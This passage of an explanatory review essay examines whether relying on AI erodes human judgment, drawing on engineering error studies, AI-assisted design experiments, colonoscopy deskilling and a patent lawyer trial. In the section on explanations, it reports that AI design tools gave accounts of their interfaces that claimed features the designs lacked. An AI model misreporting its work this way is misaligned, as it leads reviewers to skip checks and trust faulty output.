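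In *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2021) returned to the same interviews and drew 145 pieces of information from them. He now used eight categories: comparison, rule of thumb, information check, visualisation, extreme value, previous experience, field and other. An extreme-value check presumably means changing an input so far that the right answer becomes obvious. For example, the clinic's beam shouldn't bend if it carries no load. This check takes some understanding of physics but hardly any arithmetic.

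The younger half of Hanson's engineers started work around 1998 or later, when analysis software was already standard. If they contributed their share of the cases, people can learn to catch errors without a career of hand calculation, although these engineers probably did plenty of it at university. But the interviews can't show how good any of the engineers were at catching errors, because they can only describe the errors that somebody found. The interviews also can't show whether the older engineers caught more.

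In 28 of the 67 specific cases, the engineer had found a mistake in their own work. In the other 39, they had found someone else's mistake or someone else had found theirs. Hanson takes this as evidence for a second reviewer, but he notes that many interviewees were senior people who spent much of their time reviewing, and that people may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes. In 2021 he concluded that the engineers who create designs should share responsibility for checking them. In delegated ideation, no engineer creates the design, so that first check may disappear unless the reviewer takes it on.

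Hanson also describes what sounds like overreliance in an opinion piece, *Blinded by the Byte*. He writes that deadlines lead engineers to postpone or ignore quality control, and that precise-looking numbers can make them overlook how much a result depends on its assumptions.

### The catapult with the wrong arms

In *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (2012), Troy Savoie and Daniel Frey of MIT tested directly whether engineers notice a wrong result. They gave 54 engineers a simulation of a toy catapult and asked them to make the ball land as close as possible to a target 2.44 metres away. The engineers worked at Draper Laboratory, which designs space and defence equipment. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and most had graduate degrees.

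The engineers could change seven things about the simulated catapult, each with two settings, including the launch angle, the number of rubber bands and whether the arm was magnesium or aluminium. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the two arms in the simulation. Aluminium is heavier, so an aluminium arm should throw the ball less far than a magnesium one, but in the simulation it threw the ball farther. Savoie and Frey didn't tell the engineers about the swap and told them only to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them.

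Savoie and Frey randomly assigned each engineer to one of two procedures. Half changed one setting at a time and kept each change that improved the throw. The other half used a fractional factorial plan, a standard statistical method that varies many settings at once to get more information from a few trials. These engineers ran eight prescribed combinations, any two of which differed in four of the seven settings, and then received an estimate of how much each setting mattered.

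Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which setting was the problem. Of the 27 engineers who changed one setting at a time, 14 identified the arm, compared with only 1 of the 27 who used the statistical plan. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Before using the simulation, the engineers had predicted whether changing each setting would increase or decrease the ball's distance. The two groups did about equally well, so knowledge does not explain the difference between them. Engineers with better predictions were more likely to find the mistake, but the procedure mattered more. Savoie and Frey estimate that someone using the statistical plan would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to offset that plan's disadvantage. In a typical group, that score would be higher than those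 of about 98% of their colleagues.

Savoie and Frey think the statistical plan made it too hard for engineers to predict the result. An engineer who changes only the arm knows whether the result should rise or fall. If the arm, the angle, the ball and the number of rubber bands all change at once, the engineer must estimate and add four effects, and almost any result could seem right.

Video recordings support this explanation. Savoie and Frey had everyone predict each result before seeing it, and two independent raters judged whether the engineer looked surprised.

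| Looked surprised | When the mistake affected the comparison | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| One setting at a time | 22 of 26 (85%) | 52 of 131 (40%) |
| Statistical plan | 22 of 46 (48%) | 43 of 102 (42%) |

Engineers using the statistical plan made predictions, as Silman recommends, but the predictions were too uncertain for a wrong result to stand out. These engineers were about as surprised by correct results as by wrong ones. The engineers who changed one setting at a time usually looked surprised when the mistake showed, but almost half of them still didn't identify it afterwards. Some may have decided that their understanding of the physics was wrong and the simulation was right.

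The gap has other possible explanations. At the end, the engineers using the statistical plan saw an estimate that the arm had the opposite effect to the one physics predicts. Savoie and Frey suggest that they may have forgotten their predictions by then, been tired from the more demanding procedure, or trusted a respected statistical method too much to challenge it. If tiredness was the cause, the gap might disappear in a real project that lasts weeks. The experiment also used only one simulation, one mistake and one company.

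Even so, this is strong evidence that skilled people can miss an error because of how they receive the results. The clinic's architect may have the same problem, since her AI-generated plans also differ in several ways at once. Savoie and Frey advise engineers to pick a case they understand well and change as little as possible until they can predict the result. The architect could take one plan, have the program move only the pharmacy, and see whether the corridors change as she expects.

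Complicated procedures could also keep newcomers from learning. Savoie (2010), in *Human detection of computer simulation mistakes in engineering experiments*, points out that people learn new concepts most effectively by observing something unexpected and finding out why it happened. An engineer who never has firm expectations seldom learns this way. The senior engineers at Draper already knew that a heavier arm throws less far, but a graduate who started with the statistical plan might take much longer to find out.

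### Two structures that failed

In January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow, hours after several thousand people had watched a basketball game there. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars. Ferguson cites the engineer Henry Petroski, who pointed out that engineers seldom built such frames before computers because the calculations were so laborious. Petroski thought that answers with six or more digits could give engineers "an unwarranted confidence" in them.

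Investigators blamed the bracing of the long bars in the top layer of the roof. Snow squeezed these bars lengthwise, which can make a slender bar suddenly buckle sideways. The design relied on braces to hold the bars at their midpoints, but some of the braces didn't do this effectively. A slender bar's buckling load falls with the square of its unsupported length, so a bar that loses its middle brace buckles at about a quarter of the load. An engineer can calculate this in one line, but would do so only after asking whether the braces worked.

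During construction, the builders also measured the roof sagging about twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted. The designers learned of the difference but didn't treat it as a serious problem. They had designed the roof in the early 1970s, so they had presumably learned to calculate by hand. Their mistake looks more like overreliance on the computer analysis than lost skill, since they didn't need to calculate by hand to see that the measured sag was about twice the predicted one.

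In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test. Its designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. Investigators found that the pieces were too crudely shaped in some places, and that the analysis had underestimated by almost half the shear force in certain walls, which is the force that tends to slice through them. The steel reinforcement in those walls was also badly anchored. One wall cracked, and the pumps couldn't keep up with the water.

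No one could have analysed the whole platform by hand, but an engineer could have done a rough check of one wall. Each of these walls spanned between its supports much like a beam, with the sea pressing along its length, so each end had to carry half the load. The engineer could have multiplied the water pressure by half the span and compared the result with the computer's figure. The same reasoning gives 60 kilonewtons at each end of the clinic's beam, and the platform's designers surely knew how to do this calculation.

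## What happens to designers' judgment when AI supplies the ideas?

Structural analysis software took over calculations, but engineers still proposed the structure. Generative AI can propose the design too, which may leave the designer mainly to judge it. Researchers have run several experiments on people who design this way, but in most they scored the finished designs or asked participants how the work felt. Evidence about judgment therefore tends to come from small details, such as which of their own designs participants liked best.

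### Prompt, inspect, select, revise

The designer starts by writing a prompt that describes what she wants. The system produces one or more designs. She inspects them, selects one or rejects them all, and revises by writing another prompt or changing the design herself.

For *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded students using an image generator while they designed a research laboratory. The students wrote between 3 and 26 prompts each. Sometimes they only restated the task ("Draw a building"), but more often they asked for something specific, such as "Add a courtyard." One student picked an image and wrote, "Now make the building shorter, while maintaining the gabled roof." Another wrote, "Too spiky, try again."

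| Step | What the person still does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Decides what to ask for | Decides everything the prompt leaves out |
| Inspect | Looks for faults and unplanned effects | |
| Select | Chooses one design or rejects them all | Determines which designs there are to choose from |
| Revise | Decides what should change, or redraws it | Makes the change, and sometimes others nobody asked for |

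In the terms Schön and Wiggins used for Petra's school, the designer still does the seeing but shares the moving with the system. Her share of the moving depends on her prompt. If she asks for a courtyard, she is still generating, because the courtyard was her idea. When one of these students wrote "Make 5 more", the student left the moves to the system and did only the seeing.

When Petra drew her L-shaped classrooms, the rest of the school stayed the same, so she knew what had caused the effects she noticed. Image generators can make causes harder to identify. Hou, Wang and colleagues point out in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* that even identical prompts produce different images, because the programs are partly random. If a designer asks for a shorter building and the new image also has different windows and a different entrance, she can't tell which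 effects come from the change in height, much like the engineers who changed four catapult settings at once. A tool that edits one part of an image and leaves the rest alone would reduce this problem.

Designers can also spend a lot of time trying to get the AI to understand them. In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) gave 16 professional designers an hour to develop a concept for a hand-held blender with their usual AI tools. The designers' difficulty communicating with the tools correlated with the quality of their final designs. Some designers had little trouble, some kept struggling, and others adapted their approach.

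Many architects make the main design decisions before they write a prompt. According to the AIA, architects who use image generators mostly use them to develop concepts, and they give the system their own work as input. One large firm used the tools to turn rough building volumes into sketches of design options. An architect who works this way delegates much less than one who asks for twenty clinic plans from a list of rooms.

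### Thirty-six students revise a laboratory

Xiao and colleagues compared AI images with a more traditional source of ideas. The 36 students came from a range of subjects, so they first took a short course in architectural concept design. Each student then sketched a laboratory building without outside help and had 30 minutes to revise it. For the revision, half used DALL-E 3, an image generator, through ChatGPT. The other half searched ArchDaily, a website of real buildings where architects often look for precedents. Eight judges rated the sketches from before and after the revision.

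| Average score out of 5 | ArchDaily, before | ArchDaily, after | AI images, before | AI images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design performance | 2.92 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| Confidence that this design was creative | 3.47 | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Confidence in one's own creativity in general | 3.54 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 3.57 |

AI had no statistically significant effect on the quality of the designs, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out moderate harm or a large benefit. The students' general creative self-efficacy (their belief that they can produce creative work) fell in the AI group and rose in the ArchDaily group, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

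Xiao and colleagues also split the students by the score of their first sketch, calling the lower half "novices" and the upper half "experienced." Novices who used AI ended up with better designs than novices who used ArchDaily, while experienced students did about equally well with either. But the judges barely agreed with one another, scoring around 0.2 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Some of the "novices" may therefore just have been unlucky with their judges, and Xiao and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

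The poor agreement also shows how hard it would be to test judgment with early sketches. Testing whether AI users judge well requires a standard to compare their judgments with, and these eight people hardly provided one.

Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the AI group lost confidence. The image generator sometimes had difficulty interpreting prompts or producing a specific architectural concept, which may have made students feel less competent. Students may also have felt that the designs were less their own, or the AI's images may have raised their standards for what counts as creative. Higher standards would change judgment, perhaps usefully, since an architect might then reject more of the clinic plans. But an architect with less faith in her own ideas might hesitate to overrule the AI. Students answered questions only about their own creativity, so their answers can't show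 whether either of these would happen.

Both groups got ideas from outside and then drew the revised building themselves. So the experiment compares using AI images with using photographs of real buildings. It doesn't compare either with designing without outside ideas.

### What AI did for experts and novices

Hou and colleagues looked separately at ideation, when people search for ideas, and implementation, when they turn one idea into a finished design. In a laboratory experiment, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. Hou and colleagues counted the 84 who were studying design as experts. The researchers randomly gave students an image generator for the ideation stage, the implementation stage, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work after each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity.

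In the ideation stage, AI helped experts and novices about equally. Ratings rose by 76% for novelty, 97% for complexity and 24% for relevance. These percentages overstate the gains, because the average novelty score at this stage was below 2 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some of the gain may come from how finished the work looked. People with AI could submit a fully rendered image, while people without it sketched and spent roughly four to eight minutes less on this stage. Raters would probably score a rendered image as more complex even if the idea behind it was no better.

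The results for the implementation stage depended more on expertise. Novices who had AI only in this stage improved their posters more than novices without it. Experts did not gain significantly in creativity and took 57% longer, about 12 extra minutes. AI helped novices significantly more than experts with complexity, but the differences between the groups in novelty and relevance could easily be due to chance.

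In the field experiment, 120 working designers created advertisements for a farm product from a low-income region as part of a real competition. They used Midjourney V6.1, a newer image generator than the one the students had. Using AI in the ideation stage raised their novelty scores by about 2.7 points. Using it only in the implementation stage brought no significant creative gain and added about 15 minutes to their work. The earlier result for experts was therefore repeated with professionals and a better tool. The experiment included only experts, so it can't confirm that novices would have done any better.

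### Fixation or careful checking?

Hou and colleagues attribute the experts' results to expertise fixation, in which well-practised methods keep people from finding or using better ones. Their main illustration is from chess, where researchers gave expert players positions they could win with a familiar five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Most players chose the familiar sequence. Experts like these often believe they are looking for a better solution while their attention stays on the familiar one.

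Hou and colleagues looked for this in designers by counting changes in the screen recordings. Professionals who used AI only in the implementation stage added or edited an average of 16.3 elements, compared with 13.0 for professionals without AI. The group using AI also said the work departed from their normal routine. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts struggled to fit the AI's output to their way of working.

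But the experts may have made more changes because they noticed more faults. A designer who notices that the lettering is hard to read and the shadows fall in two directions will make more corrections than one who notices neither. Hou and colleagues cite research in which senior medical coders gained less from an AI tool because they were more likely to spot its mistakes. If so, the experts took 15 minutes longer because their judgment was good. The answers about routine don't show which explanation is right, since correcting somebody else's poster would feel unfamiliar in either case.

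A panel could help separate the two explanations by comparing each AI-generated poster with the expert's corrected version. If the corrections improved the posters, the experts were checking well. If the corrections only made the posters look more like the experts' usual work, fixation would be the better explanation.

Either way, these experts did not simply accept what the AI gave them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the fear that professionals will approve anything that looks finished, but its participants had time to make changes and a prize to compete for, unlike an architect who has to review twenty plans in a morning.

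In recordings from the field experiment, professionals with AI tried 3.7 ideas on average, while those without it tried 1.9. Nearly everyone in both groups took just one idea forward, and the AI users did not feel more overwhelmed by choice. The panel rated only the ideas that were taken forward, so we don't know whether the professionals kept their best ones.

### More creative but no more useful

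In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people make social media advertisements for a university research group. All had some experience of graphic design, but few were likely to be professionals, as the researchers recruited mainly on and around a campus. Everyone spent 25 minutes designing with ChatGPT's image generator and 25 minutes without AI, and half used AI first. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers then rated the 105 advertisements without knowing which involved AI.

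Clients and volunteers both found the AI-supported advertisements more creative and weirder. Only the volunteers found them more attractive. The estimated difference in usefulness was almost exactly zero in both groups. Clients liked the bright colours but complained that some AI-supported advertisements were "too busy" or had illegible text.

"Useful" here meant that clients expected an advertisement to perform well in a campaign, or that volunteers thought they would click on it, so these ratings are forecasts rather than results. If the clients tended to undervalue unusual designs, as Berg's circus managers did, the AI-supported advertisements might do better than the clients expected. But the volunteers were closer to the real audience, and they saw no advantage either.

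Fu and colleagues also asked each of the 36 designers to name their best advertisement, which required them to judge AI-supported work against work they had done without AI. Seventeen chose an AI-supported advertisement, so they did not favor AI-supported work for its novelty. Because the clients found the two kinds equally useful, good judges of usefulness would split roughly evenly, but so would people choosing at random. Comparing each designer's choice with the clients' ratings of that designer's own advertisements would help distinguish good judgment from chance.

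After each session, the designers took two short tests. In one, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, and in the other they rearranged the letters of words to make new words. Using AI made no overall difference to their scores on either test, or to their mood or confidence. The 12 people who were new to AI design tools listed more uses after working with AI (14.3 on average, compared with 12.5), but this was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

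The lack of an effect after 25 minutes with a chatbot is weak evidence about years of letting AI supply the ideas, because such a short session was unlikely to damage anyone's creative thinking. The tests also measure how well people think of uses for objects and solve word puzzles, not how well they judge advertisements.

### Getting stuck on the AI's picture

If an architect becomes fixated on an AI-generated clinic plan, she is less likely to notice that a courtyard scheme is missing. Long before image generators existed, psychologists found that people who see an example design tend to stay close to it and produce less varied and original designs themselves. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) describes this research and an experiment on whether AI-generated images have similar effects.

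Experiments on AI have had mixed results so far, according to *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a tool that lets designers steer an image generator by sketching. AI helped people reach new kinds of ideas in some experiments but left them more fixated in others. One possible cause of fixation is that people copy keywords from the brief into their prompts, which limits the images they get. Another is that AI-generated images look polished, since earlier research found that people fixate more on detailed images than on rough sketches. *Inkspire*'s developers therefore tried showing the images in a rougher form.

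Hou and colleagues are optimistic. They argue that people get attached to ideas they have worked hard on, so designers can more easily drop ideas they didn't draw. The rocket engineers who refused to rebuild their detailed CAD models fit this argument. As evidence, Hou and colleagues report that people with AI tried more ideas and produced more novel work. However, four pictures can all be variations on one theme, so the number of ideas a person tries doesn't show how widely they searched.

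AI can also make one person's work more novel while making everyone's work more alike. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 24 tasks to five AI tools that build user interfaces for apps and websites. The tools' designs varied in colour but were similar in layout and general appearance. If the same is true of floor plans, an architect who suspects that something is missing from her twenty plans can't rely on a second program to suggest the courtyard, and may have to think of it herself.

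These experiments mostly measure fixation in what people produce. A fixated reviewer might instead reject a good courtyard plan because it doesn't resemble the first attractive image she saw. Researchers could test this by showing some reviewers a polished AI-generated plan, then having all reviewers rank the same alternatives.

### Explanations that don't match the design

Many AI tools produce a written explanation along with the design. A reviewer could use the explanation to decide what to check, or she could read it and conclude that she doesn't need to check.

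Imteyaz and colleagues compared 120 interfaces made by five AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, with the explanations the tools gave for them. About 25% of the design reasoning in the explanations was missing from the interfaces. The figure was 34% for functional requirements, which concern how an interface behaves. For example, an explanation might describe tabs that people can operate from the keyboard, when the tabs in the interface only work with a mouse.

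These explanations resemble the pseudo-functional reasons that Saariluoma and Maarttola heard from novices, which had the right form but were wrong. The failures were also more common where they are harder to see. A reviewer can see at a glance whether a screen has three columns, but has to press some keys to find out whether the tabs work. Similarly, a note on a clinic plan might say that the receptionist can see the front door. The architect could check this by drawing a line from the desk to the door, or she could assume from the note that someone had already checked.

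The tools were even worse at meeting needs that the prompt only implied. They recognised about half of the design principles that a task required but didn't name, and four of the five tools implemented 6% or fewer of the functional ones. A reviewer who only checks whether the design matches the explanation would miss these omissions, because the explanation may not mention the missing principles.

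Imteyaz and colleagues tested the tools, not the people who use them. They argue, plausibly, that a persuasive explanation reduces scrutiny, but they didn't measure how many of the mismatches a designer would catch.

AI-generated building designs have similar problems. *Empowering Clients* (2024), which draws on an experiment and interviews with five architects, warns that AI can produce credible images of buildings that are impossible to build or that ignore the plot or physics. Architects then have to assess the images carefully, and may have to disappoint a client who already loves one. *Generative UI reshapes design practice not design relevance* (2026), a workshop paper about interfaces, similarly gives designers the job of catching requirements that the tools miss, including regulations. It describes the tools in part as "quixotic polishers of incomplete concepts", which is close to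 the illusion of completeness that Robertson and Radcliffe noticed in CAD.

Experienced designers sometimes struggle to interpret AI output. Fu and colleagues cite research by Gmeiner and colleagues in which practised CAD users had trouble understanding what AI design tools produced and how their own inputs had affected it. Some gave up on the advanced features. Expertise in making designs may therefore not transfer automatically to judging AI-generated ones, although the difficulty might fade with practice.

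None of the studies described here planted faults in AI-generated floor plans, digital models or machine parts and counted how many faults designers found. Savoie and Frey did something similar with a catapult simulation in 2012, so the method is available. Without such a test, nobody can say how often an architect would notice a door that blocks an escape stair, or whether she would notice it more often in a colleague's plan.

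### What designers say about their judgment

A job can involve more judging while the people who do it become worse at judging. People who write about AI and design often say that judgment is becoming more important, and an AIA article describes architects as editors who define the questions, refine the prompts and select "what is worth developing further". This may well be true of the job, but it doesn't show that architects' judgment is improving or even holding steady.

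Huang and Poon (2026), in *SuperSkillsStack*, analysed what 80 teams of design students wrote about using AI in their projects. All 80 described using what Huang and Poon call taste, the ability to evaluate and refine ideas. However, the course had asked the teams to describe situations where AI didn't work well and what they did about it, so it is unsurprising that they mentioned making judgments. Nobody tested whether those judgments were right.

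The teams said they caught mistakes when the AI's suggestions didn't match what they had seen on visits to the places they were designing for, which included healthcare clinics and food markets. An architect who has watched the queue at the old pharmacy could likewise reject a plan that doesn't fit what she saw, even if she has drawn no plans herself. So at least part of good judgment may come from knowing the site and its users.

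*Between Assistance and Autonomy* (Chang and Khodadadi, 2026) reports early findings from six graduate students in an architecture seminar. All six stressed the need to stay in control of the design process, and students said it was essential to have a clear idea of the design before consulting AI. One felt they understood the material less because AI had done "all of the preliminary work and reading". The seminar had taught the students to verify AI output and consider the risks of relying on it too much, so some of their answers may repeat what they were taught.

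Researchers have also begun to study more experienced designers. Jiajuan Li and colleagues studied how AI tools influence senior architects' design decisions, according to a notice from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Prof. Stephen Jia Wang's Team Presents GenAI and Emotion-Aware Companion Design Research* (2026). In *Exploring Design Practice with Generative AI*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sought the perspectives of design professionals in architecture, engineering and construction. Such professionals are well placed to describe how AI has changed their work, but they can't report faults they didn't notice.

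Some designers also use AI to help check designs. Of the 16 professionals in Cavallin and Spagnol's study, all regular AI users, 44% said they used it when validating and refining designs. AI may catch errors they would have missed, but using it this way also gives them less practice at finding errors on their own.

### One semester in a design studio

None of the studies described here tracks designers' judgment over months of letting AI generate their ideas. The experiments last from 30 to about 90 minutes, which is long enough to show overreliance but too short to show skill decay. The longest study, *From Architects to Constructors*, observed 40 third-year architecture students at a Central Asian university who spent the autumn of 2024 designing a cultural centre.

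The teachers let students decide whether to use AI. Over the semester, 38% used image generators, 46% developed their designs without AI, and the remaining 16% did little work of either kind and barely progressed. By the final review, the students who worked without AI had become better at connecting architectural theory to their design decisions. The AI users had visually developed proposals, but the observers found it harder to trace how their stated concepts had led to decisions about space, form or function.

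If AI caused this difference, it seems to have kept a skill from forming. These students were still learning to turn a concept into a building, and the image generator let them skip some of that work. But they had chosen whether to use AI, and those who already found it hard to get from a concept to a plan may have been the most eager for help. In that case, the difference existed before the semester began. The observers presumably also knew who had used AI, which could have affected how they heard the explanations.

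Explaining a decision is also different from making a good one. Saariluoma and Maarttola's experts could seldom explain their choices, yet they designed better than the novices. A student who can't say why the entrance faces the square may have copied the AI, or she may have seen that it belonged there. Her teachers could learn more about her judgment by asking her what is wrong with another student's plan.

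## Do established experts lose skill after delegating work to AI?

The design experiments with AI were too short to show skill decay, but researchers have studied experts for longer in other professions, including medicine and patent law. Judgment is also easier to score in some of those jobs because the questions have a definite answer, such as whether a patient has a growth in the bowel.

A good test would measure the same experts' unaided performance before and after a period of delegating work to AI, and compare them with similar experts who carry on as before. The comparison is needed because performance can change over a few months for other reasons, such as a heavier workload. Such tests are rare. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, reviewed research on what people retain after working with generative AI and found that most of it covers periods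 of minutes to weeks.

### Looking for growths without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

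| Colonoscopies without AI | Three months before AI arrived | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |

At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The six-point drop was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

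This is evidence about judgment rather than production. Spotting a growth among the folds of the bowel is like spotting a door that blocks the escape stair, because nobody disputes that either is a problem. The doctors had trained long before the AI arrived, so any decline in their ability would be a loss of skill they already had.

But the Polish doctors had handed over part of the judging, while the architect in the clinic example still judges the plans herself. Even if the doctors were proven to have lost skill, that would show only that people get worse at a judgment after they start sharing it with a machine. That finding would apply more directly to an architect who lets a second program check the AI's plans for her.

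### What else changed in those three months

All four centres adopted AI, so the study had no comparison group. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

The later patients included more men than the earlier ones, and men have more adenomas, but the later patients were also younger, and younger people have fewer. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimated effect of AI stayed almost the same. They could not adjust fully for why patients had come, because they didn't know the reason for 37% of them. In a critique titled *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) concludes that differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

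The doctors were also busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 of the relevant colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The extra work may have made doctors hurry. The obvious way to check is withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

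The results with the AI switched on make these explanations more plausible. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Many trials suggest that the software helps, so one would expect the rate to rise unless the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushing. But a decline in the doctors' own skill might also explain the lower rate, even with the software's help.

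The study had only 19 doctors, so a few of them could have a large effect on the result. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Zhou adds that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

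Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, almost the same proportion as the headline rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so that part of the objection is weaker than it sounds. The figure for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady. That is more reassuring, although doctors found so few of them that the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

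### Lost skill or less looking?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they were still getting regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors who have learned to wait for a marker on the screen may keep waiting for one when the AI is off.

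In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on others. The doctors might have spent less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, for example by scheduling regular work with it switched off.

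These explanations predict different recovery times. A doctor who has got into the habit of looking less might recover within days of permanently losing the AI, while one whose visual skill has deteriorated would need longer. Budzyń and colleagues didn't test this. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

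A longer study found no loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years and compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI never declined. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, even when the AI was off, and the others stayed about the same.

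Skill decay is much easier to detect over three years than over three months. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the research team included developers of the AI. The results also differed on who is at risk: in Poland, detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, while in Japan the doctors with the highest rates improved. Local circumstances or chance explain this difference more easily than a general effect of AI on experts does.

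The Japanese results also show that the total number of findings can be a misleading measure. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection of high* (2026), points out that doctors in that study found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI. The cancer detection rate without AI was more than double the rate with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. If so, the doctors still had their skill, but the tool directed it at the wrong things. Similarly, an architect using a program that flags every misplaced chair in a clinic might find more faults in total but still miss a blocked stair.

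### Patent lawyers after ninety days

An experiment with patent lawyers is much closer to delegated ideation. A patent's claims define what its owner can stop other people from making or selling, so a badly worded claim can make a patent nearly worthless. Writing claims is generation, while redlining a draft (marking and correcting what is wrong with it) is mostly evaluation.

The economist David Autor and researchers at Google randomly assigned lawyers to work with or without an AI drafting assistant for three months. Autor (2025) set out the plan in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Lawyers would draft parts of a patent for an invention they had not seen before, then critique and redline two sample drafts, and do similar tasks again three months later. Raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would score the work on criteria such as technical accuracy, completeness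 and legal strength.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part and 91 completed the whole study. The quality of their drafting, measured while they were using AI, was 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. The later gain would move an average lawyer ahead of about 65% of colleagues.

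After 90 days, the lawyers redlined patents without AI. A summary on a Korean programming forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the details. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Among juniors, defined as those with less than seven years' experience, the AI users did no better on average. Their scores also spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones, as Autor and a co-author explain in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

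This result is the opposite of skill decay in established experts. Because assignment was random, a change in workload or type of case should have affected both groups alike, a protection the Polish study lacked. The lawyers had also delegated some generation to AI before taking a test of judgment, which is close to what the clinic's architect would face.

The result doesn't show why the seniors improved. They may have spent the three months finding fault with the AI's drafts, and so had more practice at judging than colleagues who wrote their own. They may also have learned what to look for from the tool, which Autor's plan describes as an aid for critiquing claims as well as drafting them. Because the tool assisted the lawyers rather than replacing them, some may have kept writing much of their own work, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who only approves drafts.

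The gain may be smaller than it appears. Almost a third of the lawyers didn't complete the experiment, and if those who got little from the tool were more likely to leave, the remaining AI users' results would overstate its benefit. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

### Were the newcomers worse off?

The experiment's evidence about beginners is too thin to conclude that AI stunts their skills while improving those of experts. Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and 7 of them were in the group without AI. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. An experiment of this size would probably not have detected a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or a substantial loss.

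On average, juniors who used AI judged drafts about as well as juniors who did not, so the experiment doesn't show that a skill failed to form. It does show that a junior's output can be misleading, because AI improved the juniors' drafts more than the seniors' without improving the juniors' unaided judgment. A partner who assessed juniors by their AI-assisted drafts would overrate them, much as Lawson thought juries overrated students with dazzling computer presentations. The juniors could also overrate themselves. Autor warned young professionals of this "illusion of competence" in an interview described by Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

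The seniors had drafted for years before they started using AI, and the Polish doctors had searched unaided for years. Neither group is evidence of how well someone would judge after learning the job with AI from the start.

### When people trust the tool more than themselves

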